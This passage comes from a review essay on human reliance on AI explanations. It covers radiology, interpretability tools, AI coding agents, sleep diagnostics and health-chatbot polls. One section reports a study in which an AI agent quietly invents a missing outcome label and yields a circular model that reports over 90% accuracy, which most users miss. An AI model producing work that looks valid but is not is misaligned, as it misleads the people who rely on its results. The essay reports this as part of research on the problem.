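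The breast radiologists each saw over 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on a case. After years of what they considered false alarms, most thought the tool's marks were not worth their time. The paediatric radiologists had time to look again but had little to examine. One of them judged a boy's bone age to be eight or nine, and the AI estimated close to ten. She rechecked the same X-ray and textbook, found nothing new and kept her answer.

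Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to question an AI if it can reduce their uncertainty, if they have time, and if they have rich evidence to examine. This fits the view that people benefit from help they can verify. A circle on a CT scan shows a radiologist where to look, and looking there is often enough to resolve the question, but a bone-age estimate of "11 years 8 months" gives no location to check. The marks on mammograms did show where to look, but the breast radiologists' main difficulty was judging what they had found, and an unexplained mark is little help with that. The departments also differed in disease, tool and workload, so we can't tell from the study which difference mattered most.

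A heat map might have helped the paediatric radiologists, but the hospital had not installed the one available for their algorithm. They wondered aloud which bones the AI was using, and one said that they might disagree with it if it relied on the wrist. A heat map could have shown her whether it did, though the AI might still have been right about the age even if it relied on the wrist.

The breast radiologists at Urbanside dismissed most suggestions, whereas in the mammography experiment described earlier, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists about half the time. Years of false alarms probably explain part of the difference, and a single experimental session is too short to produce that kind of weariness. Forming an opinion first may also have made the Urbanside radiologists harder to sway. Experiments on explanations mostly test for overreliance, but a busy department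 may have the opposite problem and get almost nothing from a tool it has paid for.

Lebovitz and colleagues could not tell whether ignoring the AI was a mistake. In one case, a radiologist had called a patient back for more imaging because of an area the AI had not marked, and a colleague judged the new images benign. The researchers saw this pattern more than once, which suggests that the AI could have prevented some unnecessary tests, but they had no long-term records of the patients' health to confirm it. They also could not tell whether changing their minds made the lung radiologists' diagnoses more accurate.

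A later study, *Unlocking the black box*, examined explanations through observations and 28 interviews with clinicians in Norway and Egypt, using scenarios in which the clinicians' judgement differed from the AI's. It reports that explanations led clinicians to question the AI more. This is encouraging, since the usual fear is that explanations will make people stop questioning. But people who question an AI more may still reach the wrong conclusion.

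### Engineers who misread their own tools

Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from some 30 organisations for a paper published in 2020. They found that most of the explanations in use helped engineers debug models, and that few reached the people affected by the models' decisions.

Even data scientists had trouble with interpretability tools, software that charts how each input affects a model's predictions. Also in 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues planted common faults in a dataset and watched 11 data scientists use these tools to look for them. They then surveyed 197 more. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted the charts too much. For example, the researchers had changed the ages of some high earners to 38, the average age in the data, which created an odd spike in the age chart. One data scientist couldn't explain the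 spike but accepted it because the chart clearly showed it.

Both studies predate today's chatbots, but the data scientist reacted much like the lay people who followed GPT-4V's rationales about moles. He had the skills to investigate the spike, but he used the chart as a reason not to.

### Building a model with an AI agent

Both data scientists and people who have never built a model can now hand a whole data-science job to an AI agent, a language model that writes and runs code by itself. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company do this for 30 minutes each while thinking aloud. The participants included designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists. The researchers classed eight as experts and 12 as novices, based on their self-rated data-science experience and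 skills.

The task came from a real hiring test. Participants had to predict which employees would leave a company, and the instructions noted that the data did not record who had left. If someone pastes in only the instructions, the agent invents a substitute for the missing record, then predicts that substitute from the same data it used to invent it. For instance, it might label everyone with few meetings as a leaver, then find that people with few meetings leave. The resulting accuracy is above 90%, but it doesn't measure how well the model predicts who actually leaves.

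| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Ran all the code and produced example outputs | 6 of 12 | 2 of 8 |
| Average score for valid methods | 50% | 59% |
| Average score for understanding their own work | 22% | 51% |
| Models with the circular fault | 7 of 9 | 4 of 6 |

Novices' work was on average 14.6 percentage points more complete, but they understood it less than half as well. Two designers produced everything the task required and scored zero for understanding. They could not explain how their model worked and had not realised that the data did not record who had left.

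The gap in understanding is uncertain, since it is about 1.7 times its standard error and three of the eight experts also scored zero. Those three had left most of the work to the agent. People who stayed more involved tended to understand their work better (a correlation of 0.73) and finish less of it (−0.59).

Eleven people, four of them experts, had the circular fault in their models, and none of them noticed it. Only two participants, both expert data scientists, spotted the problem or deliberately avoided it. This agrees with the experiments in which expertise reduced overreliance without eliminating it, although the reduction here is too small to distinguish from chance. The language model that Ma and colleagues used to help grade the work also sometimes missed the fault.

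Some novices tried to check the agent's work and failed. One had several agents criticise each other, and another asked the agent whether it had met all the requirements. Both finished everything without learning of the fault. A third kept reading but admitted that she could not really pick out any problems.

Participants also reviewed a flawed analysis without AI. Seven in ten noticed that it wrongly excluded people who did not use a certain tool, an exclusion stated openly in the text. Nobody noticed that the text discussed what a negative correlation would mean when the reported correlations were practically zero. To catch that error, they had to compare the words with the numbers. People likewise accepted most of the self-contradictory explanations in the experiment about South America's population.

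Before the session, participants rated how much control they usually keep when working with AI on a five-point scale, and the researchers later rated what they had actually done on the same scale. Novices overestimated their control by 1.08 points on average, while experts were about right. The comparison is not entirely fair, because participants rated their usual work, but the session's task was unfamiliar. Still, the result is a reason for caution about interviews and surveys in which people describe how carefully they check. Participants who trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in their results, but their work was no more valid or complete.

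The 30-minute limit probably exaggerates the conflict between finishing and understanding, since real applicants had several days. Thinking aloud may also have made people more careful than usual, and a practice exercise has no consequences. As Ma and colleagues say, results from 20 people at one company can suggest hypotheses but not confirm them.

Even so, the study covers the decision of how much to let an agent do, which most experiments leave out. Participants in those experiments only accept or reject a finished answer. People who work with an agent must make this decision first, and each step they hand over adds to what they must check later. One novice said that when the agent wrote a lot of code at once, she struggled to understand it, let alone fix its mistakes. Several short explanations along the way may help a novice like her more than a good one at the end.

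Another small study found a similar difference between novices and experienced users. In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis*, Wang, Karwankar and colleagues (2026) gave 18 people a tool that suggests which social media posts are relevant to a research question. Novices agreed with the AI's suggestions more than experienced users did. The study did not compare people's accuracy with the AI's, so the novices may have relied on the AI too much, or they may have been sensible to agree with it.

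### Sleep clinicians with and without explanations

A few researchers have tried to study professional work under experimental controls. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight sleep clinicians to mark arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that show up in brain waves. Clinicians count arousals when diagnosing conditions such as sleep apnoea. Each clinician worked on about 12 hours of recordings, sometimes alone, sometimes with the AI's marks, and sometimes with both its marks and explanations. The explanations highlighted the signals in the surrounding minute that had contributed most to a mark. Clinicians received the AI's help either from the start or afterwards as a check.

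When clinicians used the AI as a check afterwards, their median performance at identifying arousals was about 30% better with explanations than with marks alone. This benefit is larger than the experiments with doctors would suggest, possibly because the explanation directed clinicians to a stretch of signal they knew how to read, much as the circles directed the lung radiologists to part of the scan.

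But the result depends on what counts as a correct mark. Clinicians often disagree about arousals, especially if they work at different institutions. The AI had learned from one clinical standard, and the main results compare everyone with that same standard. Anything that made clinicians follow the AI more closely would therefore tend to raise their scores, even if they became no better at spotting its errors. The transparent version also displayed the AI's confidence and its cut-off for marking an arousal, so the highlighted signals may not fully explain the result.

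Kraft and colleagues found that seven of the eight clinicians would use the system with few or no changes. Explanations and checking afterwards both took extra time, and most of the clinicians preferred to have the AI's help from the start, which was faster. In the cognitive forcing experiments, people also disliked the designs that helped them most. A sleep clinic that let its staff choose might therefore end up with the explanations but without the check afterwards, although the 30% gain came from combining them.

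### People who ask chatbots about their health

Sleep clinicians can read the signal that an explanation points to, but most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom have no comparable skill. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 2,480 adults in May 2026 and found that 29% used AI tools for health information at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024. The 2026 share amounts to more than 70 million people. KFF did not ask about medical training, but few adults have any, so most of these people cannot check an answer that depends on it.

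In the newer poll, 56% of all adults were at least somewhat confident that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot, as were 69% of those who used AI for health every month. Regular users may have learned from experience, or confident people may be more likely to become regular users. In 2024, KFF had found that 56% were not confident, although that question covered chatbot information of every kind. The newer poll did not test whether people's confidence was justified. The science experiment gives some reason to doubt it, since people who could not solve a problem themselves did little better than guessing when they judged the AI's answers.

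People can make up for this by asking a doctor. In a poll from February and March, KFF (2026) found that 58% of those who had used AI for advice about their physical health in the past year followed up with a doctor or other health care provider. For mental health, the figure was 42%.

These figures may overstate how many dangerous errors a professional gets to correct, because the AI's answer can influence whether someone follows up. In the same poll, 16% of all adults had used AI to help decide whether to seek medical care. If a chatbot wrongly tells a patient that her mole is melanoma, she will probably see a doctor, who can correct the mistake. She has less reason to go if it wrongly tells her that the mole is harmless, and the more convincing its explanation is, the less likely anyone is to discover the error.

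DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) connects KFF's findings with the way rationales swayed lay people in the dermatology experiment. The connection is reasonable, but the poll also covers a use that the experiment did not. About one in five adults had asked AI to explain a medical test, lab result or diagnosis. Among people who used AI for health, 28% said a major reason was that their test results had arrived before they could discuss them with a provider. These people already have a result from a laboratory or a doctor and want the chatbot only to explain it, so they are not deciding whether to accept an AI's diagnosis. The explanation can mislead them even if the result is correct, for example by wrongly describing an abnormal value as nothing to worry about.

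Some people use AI for health information because they have trouble seeing a provider. About one in five users told KFF that a major reason was that they could not afford to see one, and a similar share said it was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Among users under 30, 38% gave that second reason. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, reports slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care. A warning to "ask your doctor" is of little use to these people, so they depend more than other readers on what the explanation lets them check for themselves.
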